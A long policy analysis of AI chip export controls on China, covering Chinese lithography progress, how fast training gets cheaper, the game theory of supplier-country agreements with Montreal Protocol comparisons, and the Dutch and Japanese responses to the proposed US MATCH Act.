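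EUV is much further away. In 2026 the Chinese startup Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype EUV light source with an output of just over 15 watts. ASML has used 250-watt sources in mass production since 2018, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. The gap is probably even wider. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that Langdao seems to measure power where the light is produced, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected the light.

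Langdao expects commercializing the source to take another three to five years, and a complete machine also needs extremely precise optics and a stage to move the wafer. Jo (2026) was similarly sceptical of Chinese claims in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Analysts cited by World Journal think China will need at least ten years to match today's EUV technology.

Chinese firms are advancing faster in other tools. Soha reports that Bernstein expects their share of China's market for chipmaking tools to rise from just over a quarter now to 52 percent in 2028. If a club waited until then to agree on a broad list, Chinese factories might no longer need many of the items on it.

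### How fast training gets cheaper

Chip controls also become less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would no longer stop anyone from training a system that takes 10^26 FLOP today once the compute required had fallen 100-fold. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, this takes log 100 ÷ log g years. The table gives this time for different values of g.

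| Estimate | Annual reduction in compute needed | Years until 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 times | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | 1.1 |

The threefold estimate covers pre-training, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. It relies on a formula for the model's prediction error, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. A, B, α and β are constants. Researchers assumed that better methods made each parameter and piece of data more useful every year. They calculated how quickly this usefulness must have grown to explain the results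 of models from 2012 to 2023.

For the sixfold estimate, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put scores from different benchmarks on a common scale, so that models that had taken different tests could be compared. It then estimated how much ability depended on training compute and how much on release date. As a check, it looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. The results varied enormously, and the paper warned that a careless comparison could imply a gain of more than 200 million times (5^12) in a single year.

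The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pre-training. For each level of ability, the post fitted a line through the models that set successive records for reaching that level with the least compute. The median of these lines implied a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed each year, and a weighted average implied a 60-fold reduction. The post forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

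Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these methods and estimates about 10-fold progress, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and some train their models to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress. The economist Parker Whitfill's *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* describes another problem. If the developers with the best methods also use the most compute, the usual calculation credits compute with gains that came from the methods, and so underestimates progress. If they use less compute, it overestimates progress. Epoch says the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of its own estimates.

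A developer with few chips may also be unable to get some of the savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The conclusion is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to 10^23. If it is right, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the efficiency gains that threaten it.

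Even under the slower estimates, a fixed threshold would not last long. At 40 percent of peak speed, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would let people keep undeclared can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. A system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only that much after about 5.6 years at the threefold rate, or 3.5 years at the sixfold rate. In *The Closing Window*, MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) expects compute limits to become unworkable at some point if progress continues, for example when one consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

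More efficient training undermines a policy of staying ahead much less, because the leaders can use the same methods on more chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If that continued for 4.2 years, the largest runs would use about 850 times today's compute. By then, a country whose chip supply had not grown could build today's frontier systems but would be far behind the new ones.

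### Open weights and copied answers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models without paying to train them. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones on its index of benchmark scores. This probably understates the lag, because developers can tune a model to the tests and companies keep some of their best models private. Still, Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, and three months is a short delay for a country with perhaps a seventh of the world's compute. Epoch's review also mentions DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model within months while using less training compute.

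Developers can also copy a strong model's abilities through distillation, in which they ask it many questions and train a smaller model to imitate its answers. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance and took 3 percent of the compute to train. A Chinese company that distilled an American model would need an account and many queries, but it would not have to import a chip. The new model would be unlikely to surpass the original by imitation alone, so someone would still have to pay for the first large training run.

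Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training, but a cluster of a few chips can run a copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a country runs, and therefore how many customers it can serve or automated researchers it can use. But they would hardly hinder a small group that wanted one copy for a cyberattack.

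Governments that want to stop dangerous systems have to act before the weights become public. A supplier club could keep China short of chips and still fail to stop such systems if an American company published a dangerous model's weights.

### What the controls have achieved

Controls on tools and memory have probably done more than controls on finished chips. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting for its Rubin chips. Epoch attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls, which deny SMIC better lithography tools and Huawei foreign memory. It says the controls have made competing with Nvidia "far harder, slower, and more expensive".

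The history of chip performance supports this. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the gap between the best Chinese and Western chips shrank from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold with Huawei's Ascend 910C. But Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's processor dies from TSMC by getting around export controls. Now that Huawei depends on SMIC, Epoch puts the gap at about sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Part of the change may come from comparing the chips on different kinds of calculation, but China seems to have stopped catching up.

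The effect of withholding finished chips is harder to measure. A Council on Foreign Relations report, as summarized by TrendForce, estimated that three million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own chipmakers could supply in any year until at least 2028 or 2029, which suggests the earlier ban withheld a great deal. But when the United States allowed sales, the Chinese government held them up. The 600,000 H200s that reportedly sat in Hong Kong in November had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year. World Journal reports that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told large AI companies that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor. China's shortage is therefore partly its government's choice, though years of American restrictions gave it a reason to make that choice.

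Even without controls on chips, China would probably have had less compute than the United States. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. They therefore have less money for data centres, though a shortage of chips may be one reason they earn less. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling.

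American controls are only one cause of the growth of Chinese chip suppliers. *Stack battles* (2026) attributes Huawei's captive market to those controls combined with Chinese subsidies, cheap energy and procurement rules. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. The Chinese government wanted a chip industry long before 2022, so some of that growth would have come without the controls. Better training methods would also have spread without them, although a shortage of chips gives Chinese developers an extra reason to find ways to use less computing power.

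Chip controls have helped the United States preserve a large lead over China in compute, which has produced a much smaller lead in models. They have done little to prevent dangerous systems, because 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, where the controls don't limit training. That concentration would make a future treaty easier to enforce, since inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute by visiting relatively few large data centres.

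### Signs that the window is closing

Barnett, who works for an organization that wants a halt, warns that governments may not recognize the point of no return when they reach it. His distinction between reversible and irreversible losses is still useful for designing an agreement. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them. Chips that have spread to hidden sites would be difficult to find, and Barnett considers it almost impossible to undo better training methods or recall a dangerous model after its release.

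The following observations would show that chips and tools are losing their hold on frontier AI:

- Huawei's annual output passes 6 percent of Nvidia's, and most of its chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- SMIC makes AI chips in volume on Chinese immersion DUV machines, or a Chinese company prints working chips with a complete EUV machine of its own.
- A Chinese developer trains one of the world's best models entirely on Chinese chips.
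- Before 2029, someone uses less than 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took 10^26 in 2026. That would mean compute requirements were falling faster than sixfold a year.
- Developers train a frontier model across many small clusters in different places, each below the size that a treaty would require owners to declare.
- AI systems can do most AI research themselves. They could then find better training methods even if governments restricted the work of human researchers.
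- Tests show that a model with public weights can give serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Controlling its use would mean monitoring even the small clusters that could run it.

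## Why supplier governments join or stay out

Chinese factories will need foreign tools and memory for several more years, so the governments that host the suppliers can still block sales. Whether a government does so depends heavily on what it expects the others to do. If several countries make substitutes, one seller outside the agreement can fill the orders that members turn down, and the members lose sales without cutting off the supply. A restriction can work with only one country's consent if that country is the only source.

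Emily Kilcrease based her advice to the US government on this distinction in *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, which she wrote for War on the Rocks soon after the American rules of October 2022. She thought each ally should concentrate on the tools that its own firms dominate, and match American controls where its firms might replace an American tool. She did not think allies had to copy every American control. Applying the same test leads to very different results at different layers of the chip supply chain.

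| Layer | Governments that must agree | Who could still undo the denial |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Nobody for years |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands and Japan | Chinese makers, if their first machines prove reliable |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | United States, Japan and, for some tools, several others | Chinese toolmakers, which are gaining quickly |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and United States | CXMT, from a very low base |
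| AI chips | United States, while Nvidia and AMD lead | Huawei, in limited numbers, and smugglers |
| Rented compute | Every country with large data centres | Any country that stays out |

Germany or the United States could stop a sale of EUV machines even if the Dutch government wanted to allow it, because ASML needs German optics and American parts. Any supplier of a necessary part can block a machine in this way, but a supplier's refusal to sell a whole machine can be undermined if a rival sells its own. Agreement is hardest to reach for rented compute, because a barred customer needs only one willing host.

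### Three toolmaking states

Suppose three states make interchangeable chipmaking tools, and each earns 10 a year from sales to the target country. If all three deny the tools, each loses 10 in sales and gains 12 in security, a net gain of 2. If one keeps selling, the denial fails. The other two each lose 10 and gain no security, while the seller keeps its sales and gains another 6 in orders diverted from them.

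| What the other two do | Result for a state that denies | Result for a state that sells |
|---|---|---|
| Both deny | 2 | 6 |
| One denies, one sells | -10 | Above 0, from a share of the diverted orders |
| Both sell | -10 | 0 |

Selling gives each state the better result in every row, so each stays out, and all three end up at 0 although they would all prefer 2. Economists call this a prisoners' dilemma. The three governments in the example agree completely about the danger, so better intelligence briefings would not change the outcome.

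Under a minimum participation clause, the agreement binds nobody until all three governments have joined, so a government that signs no longer risks losing 10 while a rival keeps selling. It gets 2 if the others join too, and 0 if it stays out, because everyone then goes on selling.

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them, as Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003) note in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*. An agreement on chipmaking tools, though, would have to name the countries that must ratify it. Pax Silica has 24 signatories, and an agreement that needed any 20 of them could take effect without Japan. Naming countries also lets each one hold out for more. In the example, the other two states stand to gain 4 between them, so the last to sign could demand almost that much.

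Once the agreement is in force, members again have an incentive to sell to the target. A member that secretly keeps selling gets 6 instead of 2, so it gains from cheating unless the expected penalty exceeds 4. If the other members have an even chance of detecting the sales, the penalty must exceed 8 to deter cheating. If they have a one-in-four chance, it must exceed 16, which is more than the state earns from the target in a year.

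### When a threat is believable

The simplest penalty is for the other two states to end the agreement and resume selling. The threat is believable in this example because they each lose 10 if they keep denying tools while the third state sells, and can return to 0 by selling too. If the agreement ended for good, a state that had cheated for one year would lose its extra 4 within the next two years. But once the cheating state promised to comply, all three would gain by restarting the agreement immediately, so that state might reasonably expect to be forgiven.

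*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) examines why states join treaties or stay out. No outside authority can force a sovereign state to keep a treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing. That means no country gains by staying out or cheating, and the others would rather punish a violator than ignore the violation.

In his model there are N identical countries, of which z cooperate. A country that cooperates gets −c + dz, and one that doesn't gets bz. Here c is the cost of cooperating, while d and b are the benefits that each cooperating country brings to a cooperator and to a non-cooperator. Under his conditions, a self-enforcing agreement can sustain full cooperation only if

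N ≤ (b + c) / d.

With b = d = 3 and c = 4, the limit is 2.33 countries, so even three are too many. If all three cooperate, each gets 5. If one drops out, it gets 6, and the other two get 2 each if they continue cooperating or 0 if they stop. They therefore continue, and the third country free rides, benefiting without contributing. With b = d = 1 and c = 149, as many as 150 countries could cooperate, but each would contribute 149 to receive 150. Barrett concludes that cooperation is hardest to sustain where the potential gains are largest, because countries that threaten to stop cooperating if another drops out would then lose the most by doing so.

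An agreement among makers of perfect substitutes is easier to hold together than this model suggests, because two of them achieve nothing without the third and so have no reason to continue if it leaves. Real tools are imperfect substitutes: if the Dutch stopped selling immersion DUV machines and Japan did not, Chinese factories would still lose their main supplier. The more the remaining members can achieve after one leaves, the less credible it is that they would abandon the agreement.

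The United States weakened that threat when it imposed controls alone in October 2022. A government that has already stopped its own sales can hardly make stopping conditional on an ally doing the same. The ally in the example would then compare 2 from joining with 6 from selling, instead of 2 with 0. A minimum participation clause is therefore most useful before any government has imposed the controls.

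Barrett also argues that a treaty strong enough to stop members from leaving will stop them from cheating too, since the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member. But his model assumes that every country can see what the others do. A toolmaking state that left openly would end up with a payoff of 0 once the others resumed sales, while one that sold secretly would get 6 for as long as the secret lasted.

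### Penalties for staying out

Trade measures against non-parties make staying out less attractive. If they work, each government wants to join once enough others have, and the main difficulty is getting enough governments to join first. But Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, warns that punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them. This makes a harsher penalty less credible, although it would deter more if other governments believed it would be imposed.

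Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, compares a trade penalty that worked with a climate penalty that could not. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to take effect in December 2003. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the EU tariffs were due. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. The country could avoid this penalty by insisting on a generous limit for that period or by missing its target again.

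In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposes a club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff, perhaps 2 percent, on everything they import from non-members. In his simplest model without penalties, ten identical countries form five pairs, and the average carbon price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level. He wanted a penalty that would not hurt the countries imposing it, and a tariff can benefit them because a large buyer gets better terms from foreign sellers who want to keep the market. He estimated that staying out of a club that everyone else had joined would cost the United States about $10 billion a year. His calculations suggest that low tariffs could bring high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a ton.

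Nordhaus says a successful club needs a shared benefit, a gain for every member, a cheap way to exclude or penalize outsiders, and members who don't want to leave. A chip club would struggle to exclude outsiders from its main benefit. If denying chipmaking tools to China makes the Netherlands safer, it does so whether or not the Dutch have joined. The club would therefore have to offer members another benefit that it could withhold from outsiders.

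Baker suggests denying AI chips to states that do not take part in an agreement. This could work against a country that buys chips but makes no chipmaking tools. It would be a poor threat against the Netherlands, since TSMC needs Dutch machines to make the chips.

The foreign direct product rule is a more precise penalty, because it can forbid the diverted sales that make staying out profitable. Kilcrease recommended exempting allies that adopted similar controls, and noted that the United States had done this for 37 countries under its extraterritorial rules on Russia. The United States gives up little by granting the exemption. But the rule applies only if the outsider's machines contain enough American technology, and allies see it as bullying.

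A uniform tariff would cover countries that the rule cannot reach. However, Nordhaus wanted to amend trade law so that targets could not legally retaliate, and chip controls have no such protection. An ally would also need to believe that joining would end the tariff, which is harder when the United States already puts tariffs on its allies' goods for other reasons.

### Payments for joining

Some governments would lose even if everyone kept the agreement. Suppose one of the three states earns 15 from the target instead of 10. It would give up 15 for security worth 12, and no minimum participation clause could make joining worthwhile. The other two gain 4 between them, so they could pay it slightly more than 3 and still gain. A sole supplier may face the same problem, since it bears the whole loss of sales while its allies share the security.

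*Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse* (Vaughan and Feng, 2022) gives two reasons to expect such cases. China's economy is far more integrated with the rest of the world than the Soviet Union's was, and many American allies see China as less of a direct threat. In the example, the first would raise the lost sales above 10, and the second would lower the security gain below 12.

Side payments can take forms other than cash. Kilcrease suggested at least five years of licences for the factories that companies such as SK Hynix and TSMC run in China, with a clear policy on what would follow. She also wanted the United States to promise political and economic support to any partner that China punished. She wanted the whole EU to back Dutch controls, since a large coalition is harder to retaliate against.

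Barrett and Nordhaus both see limits to payments. Barrett finds that payments do little by themselves, because someone must then make the payers keep paying. Nordhaus worries that members will keep renegotiating how the surplus is divided. Three countries might agree to share a surplus of 300 equally, but if a majority can decide, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. His own proposal leaves out payments, though he would not hold poor countries to the same commitments as rich ones until they reached middle income.

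An agreement among chip suppliers would probably need some payments, because their losses are so unequal. Compensation tied to a particular loss, such as a licence for an existing factory, would leave less to renegotiate than a general fund. Requiring consensus would stop two members from outvoting the third, but it would also make it easier for one to hold out.

### A leader that bears its own costs

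The effect of threats and promised payments depends on whether allies believe the government making them. The political scientist Lisa Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945. Usually one state leads and others are tempted to rely on its efforts, so the leader tries to win them over by linking sanctions to something else they want or fear. Martin found that other states cooperated more when the sanctions were costly. She argues that a leader who has accepted high costs, or worked through an international institution, will suffer more politically if it backs down, which makes its threats and promises more convincing.

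Martin's argument is in tension with the minimum participation clause. By acting first in 2022, the United States showed that it would sacrifice its own companies' sales, but it also gave up the option of refusing to act alone. The Netherlands and Japan adopted some matching controls the following year. When Trump opened H200 sales to China for a fee, the United States sacrificed less while still asking the Dutch to sacrifice. On Martin's account, that should make allies doubt American threats and promises. A standing club with published commitments would make such a reversal more embarrassing but could not prevent it.

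Cooperation among the countries imposing sanctions does not guarantee that the sanctions work. Drezner (2000) reports that repeated statistical tests found either no link between cooperation and success or a negative one. This may be because governments seek the most partners for the hardest cases. The finding may matter less for chips, because studies often judge sanctions by whether the target changes its policy. An agreement among toolmaking countries can succeed without changing Chinese policy if it keeps the machines out of China.

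### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol combined penalties for non-members with payments to poorer members. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated it in 1987 and every UN member later ratified it. Developed countries stopped using CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world did by 2010.

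Its terms dealt with each reason a government might have for staying out:

- **Trade bans with non-parties.** Members could not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out would lose those markets and suppliers.
- **A fund.** From 1990 rich countries paid the costs that developing countries incurred by complying. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007.
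- **Grace periods.** Developing countries got easier limits at first but had to reach the same end point as everyone else.

Barrett thinks the threat of a trade ban was credible because imposing the ban would have helped the members. If they had cut CFC production at home but kept trading freely, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undermined those cuts. In 2008 he reported that the threat had worked without members ever having to carry it out. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and that worked too.

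The problem was also unusually easy to agree on. Barrett estimates that the benefits of banning CFCs so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. The companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the harm was easy to explain, since a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, and that scientists largely agreed on the causes and solutions. The Protocol's design helped, but it would have achieved less on a harder problem.

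### Where AI differs

Members of the Montreal Protocol gave up CFCs themselves, and any country could join on the same terms. A supplier club instead withholds goods from an outsider that badly wants them and may offer more for them as supplies shrink. An access-for-standards agreement or a limits treaty is more like the Montreal Protocol, because a buyer can join and share the benefits.

Industry also has less to gain. CFC makers could sell their customers a substitute, but ASML has no lithography machine that prints only harmless chips. Nvidia came closest when it designed slower chips for China, but US officials decided that these were nearly as good as the originals for training AI. Chip designers would have a stronger reason to support an access agreement, since each country that met the standards would become a customer.

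Governments also disagree much more about the danger. If one of the three toolmaking states thought the denial was worth 5 in security instead of 12, it would lose 5 by joining. The other two could offer it at most 4, which would not be enough to bring it in. Better evidence about AI risks could therefore increase participation more than a larger fund would.

The Montreal Protocol was also meant to restrict trade in products that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. The parties dropped this plan after experts found it impracticable. Trager and colleagues' proposed ban on imports of AI products from uncertified countries would face the same difficulty.

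AI rules would also need revising more often than the Montreal Protocol's controls, which parties review at least every four years, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*. If the compute needed to train a given system falls threefold a year, it falls 81-fold over four years. Each revision could change who gains and who loses, giving members a new reason to leave.

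Barrett says a treaty must attract members, make them comply and require them to do something substantial, and that meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. Almost every country joined the UN's framework convention on climate change, and all of them complied, because it did not require them to cut emissions. The San Francisco Declaration is similarly easy to sign and comply with.

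He recommends separate but linked climate agreements on individual gases and industries, each enforced in its own way. The countries that host each layer of the chip supply chain could likewise make their own agreement, without waiting for the dozens of countries that host data centres. But the Netherlands would lose sales under an agreement on lithography machines and gain nothing from one on memory. The United States would probably have to link the two agreements by offering the Dutch something outside both, such as a lasting exemption from the foreign direct product rule.

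## Dutch and Japanese alignment with US controls, 2019 to 2026

The United States has pressed the Netherlands three times since 2019 to restrict exports of chipmaking tools to China, and it pressed Japan the last two times. These episodes are the best direct evidence of how supplier governments decide whether to join US controls. The main supplier was always ASML, but the United States asked for more each time and relied increasingly on its own law.

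### The EUV licence of 2019

In 2019 ASML was preparing to ship its first EUV machine to a Chinese customer. The Dutch government stopped the sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+. Amuse on X, a partisan American newsletter, says the machine contained too little American technology for US law to cover it, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. By its account, the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and the government let ASML's export licence lapse. The newsletter uses this story to argue that presidents don't need new laws to win over allies, so it may understate the pressure.

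Denying China EUV machines was easier for the Dutch than later decisions would be. ASML lost a future market but no existing EUV business in China. It had no competitor in EUV, so the Dutch did not have to wait for Japan to act. ASML has still never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). But Chinese chipmakers could still buy immersion DUV machines, and they learned to make advanced chips with them.

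### The controls of 2023 and their gaps

The American rules of October 2022 restricted US toolmakers immediately, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling to China. Japan's new licensing rules for 23 kinds of tools took effect in July 2023, and the Dutch rules for the best immersion DUV machines followed in September. Both governments wrote their own rules, which did not name China, and made their own licensing decisions. Because they acted at nearly the same time, neither had much reason to fear that the other's companies would take the orders its own companies lost.

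Two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, stayed outside the Dutch rules for another year. In late 2023 the United States began requiring American licences to sell them to some Chinese factories. ASML told shareholders in September 2024 that the Dutch government would take over this licensing because it had updated its own controls, according to the newsletter Amuse on X, which presents this as a success for flexible diplomacy. But the Dutch acted after the United States had claimed authority over Dutch machines, so the episode also supports the view that compulsion works.

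By then, Chinese firms had had 23 months to stockpile machines since the original American rules. A House investigation under John Moolenaar found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers increased their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024. Those figures include sales by American suppliers, so they do not measure only backfill by Dutch and Japanese firms.

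Besides the delay, another problem was that the new Dutch licence requirement of September 2024 did not end sales of DUV machines to China. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of these machines between 2024 and early 2026.

Servicing was another gap. US rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from maintaining tools in advanced Chinese factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan let ASML and Tokyo Electron do this work, even on machines they could no longer sell there. The article says American officials adopted stricter rules first and gave the allies time to catch up, and that Congress now thinks the grace period is over.

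### What the MATCH Act would require

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) in April 2026 to close these gaps. The bill would give officials 60 days to list the tools and Chinese plants that need controls, and would have them start negotiations with allied suppliers immediately. If an ally had not matched the American controls after 150 days, the United States could control that ally's exports itself.

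The Senate bill covers all immersion DUV machines and several kinds of deposition and etching tools. Officials could add other tools if Chinese makers did not offer enough of a comparable product to meet 75 percent of demand in the restricted countries. This test would sensibly leave out tools that Chinese factories can already buy from domestic makers.

The ban would apply to all of China for the most important tools. A separate ban would cover nearly all tools and parts going to particular companies: SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong, Huawei, and every Chinese toolmaker. Listing companies instead of individual plants would make it harder for SMIC to buy a machine for an old factory and then move it to an advanced one (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026).

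The countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China. This would protect SK Hynix and TSMC, and so reduce the cost to South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands would gain much less, because most of the sales it would lose are to Chinese-owned factories.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) is a later version of the bill that gives allies more time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended it further before approving it by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50.

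| Term | Senate bill as introduced | House substitute as offered |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Lithography | All immersion DUV machines | Machines in certain existing control categories; officials could add others |
| Servicing at listed plants | US licence required, with a policy of refusal | US licence required, with no stated policy of refusal |
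| What triggers US controls on an ally | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would materially harm US security | Officials do not certify that every allied supplier has matched |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

If Trump signed the Senate version on 20 December 2026, the Dutch would have until 19 May 2027, or 17 August with the full extension. Under the House version they would have until 17 August, or 16 October with the extension. Under both versions, officials could grant the extension only if allies were taking concrete steps to adopt matching controls.

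The Senate and House versions differ in an important way in what triggers action, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. Under the Senate bill, an administration could spare the Dutch by declining to find that delay was harming US security. Under the House version, the Commerce Department would have to act unless officials certified that every allied supplier had complied.

The US controls would reach tools that the foreign direct product rule can cover, and any other foreign tool with American content. The United States could restrict the supply of parts for any machine it could not control directly. The House version also mentions removing allies' existing licence exemptions. An ally could end the US controls by adopting equivalent ones, but the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days of finding that the ally had later weakened its controls.

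### The sponsors' case

The sponsors argue that the present arrangement is not only ineffective but unfair, because American toolmakers give up sales and servicing work in China while their foreign competitors keep some of both. Moolenaar says the bill would "create a level playing field", according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*. Each version of the bill sets a single deadline for new US controls on American tools and for allied alignment, which would avoid repeating the long gap between US and allied controls after October 2022.

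They also have a good strategic reason to focus on lithography. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls DUV machines the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain.

A servicing ban could have a faster effect than a sales ban, because it would apply to machines that China already owns. Engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron work full-time in Chinese factories, calibrating tools and replacing parts. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines could stop working within a year without this help.

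According to the article, Chinese factories would probably keep running, because most of these engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Parts would be harder to get. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, and it is unclear whether the bill would stop Japan's Gigaphoton from supplying them if ASML could no longer service the machines. Chinese suppliers such as Beijing RSLaser might provide substitutes.

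The sponsors also argue that a law would last longer than an executive policy. In 2025 Trump suspended for a year a rule that extended US controls to the affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths in return. An ally that had copied the American rule could have been left enforcing it alone. A president could not suspend the MATCH Act's controls so easily. This could reassure allies that doubt American promises, although the House version would guarantee the controls for only five years.

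### The defence bill on 3 December 2026

The MATCH Act's sponsors tried to pass it by attaching it to the annual defence bill. On 12 November, three House committee chairmen urged Congress to include it and three other export-control bills, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026).

Eastland reported that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Her unnamed sources said Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bills needed. Leaders expected to release the combined text as early as that week, but Congress had not yet passed it.

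The same sources said the three bills had changed very little, except that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines, rather than being banned from doing so outright. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* says allies would have eight months to comply, which matches both the House deadline and the Senate deadline with the full extension.

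The White House could still ask for changes. According to Amuse on X, it had asked congressional staff to limit the MATCH Act to equipment for advanced chips. In October, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Foreign Trade Council and SEMI, which represents the chip-equipment industry, had also urged senators to reconsider the export-control amendments, warning that technical definitions in a law would go out of date.

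### European and Japanese responses

The Dutch government publicly opposed the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that he wanted to ensure it did not pass. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called it "extremely unwise" shortly before a summit on 2 December, according to the Chinese state media report *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily, 2026). Dutch lawmakers urged Congress the next day to reject it.

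Much of the Dutch objection concerns who decides on export controls. The foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". A Dutch minister also repeated the complaint that the United States still let advanced AI chips go to China, according to *ASML Aktie* (2026), citing the NL Times. The AI Overwatch Act's limits on Blackwell chips would partly address this complaint, but H200 sales would remain possible.

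Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Germany has its own industry to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf are among ASML's main suppliers. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains.

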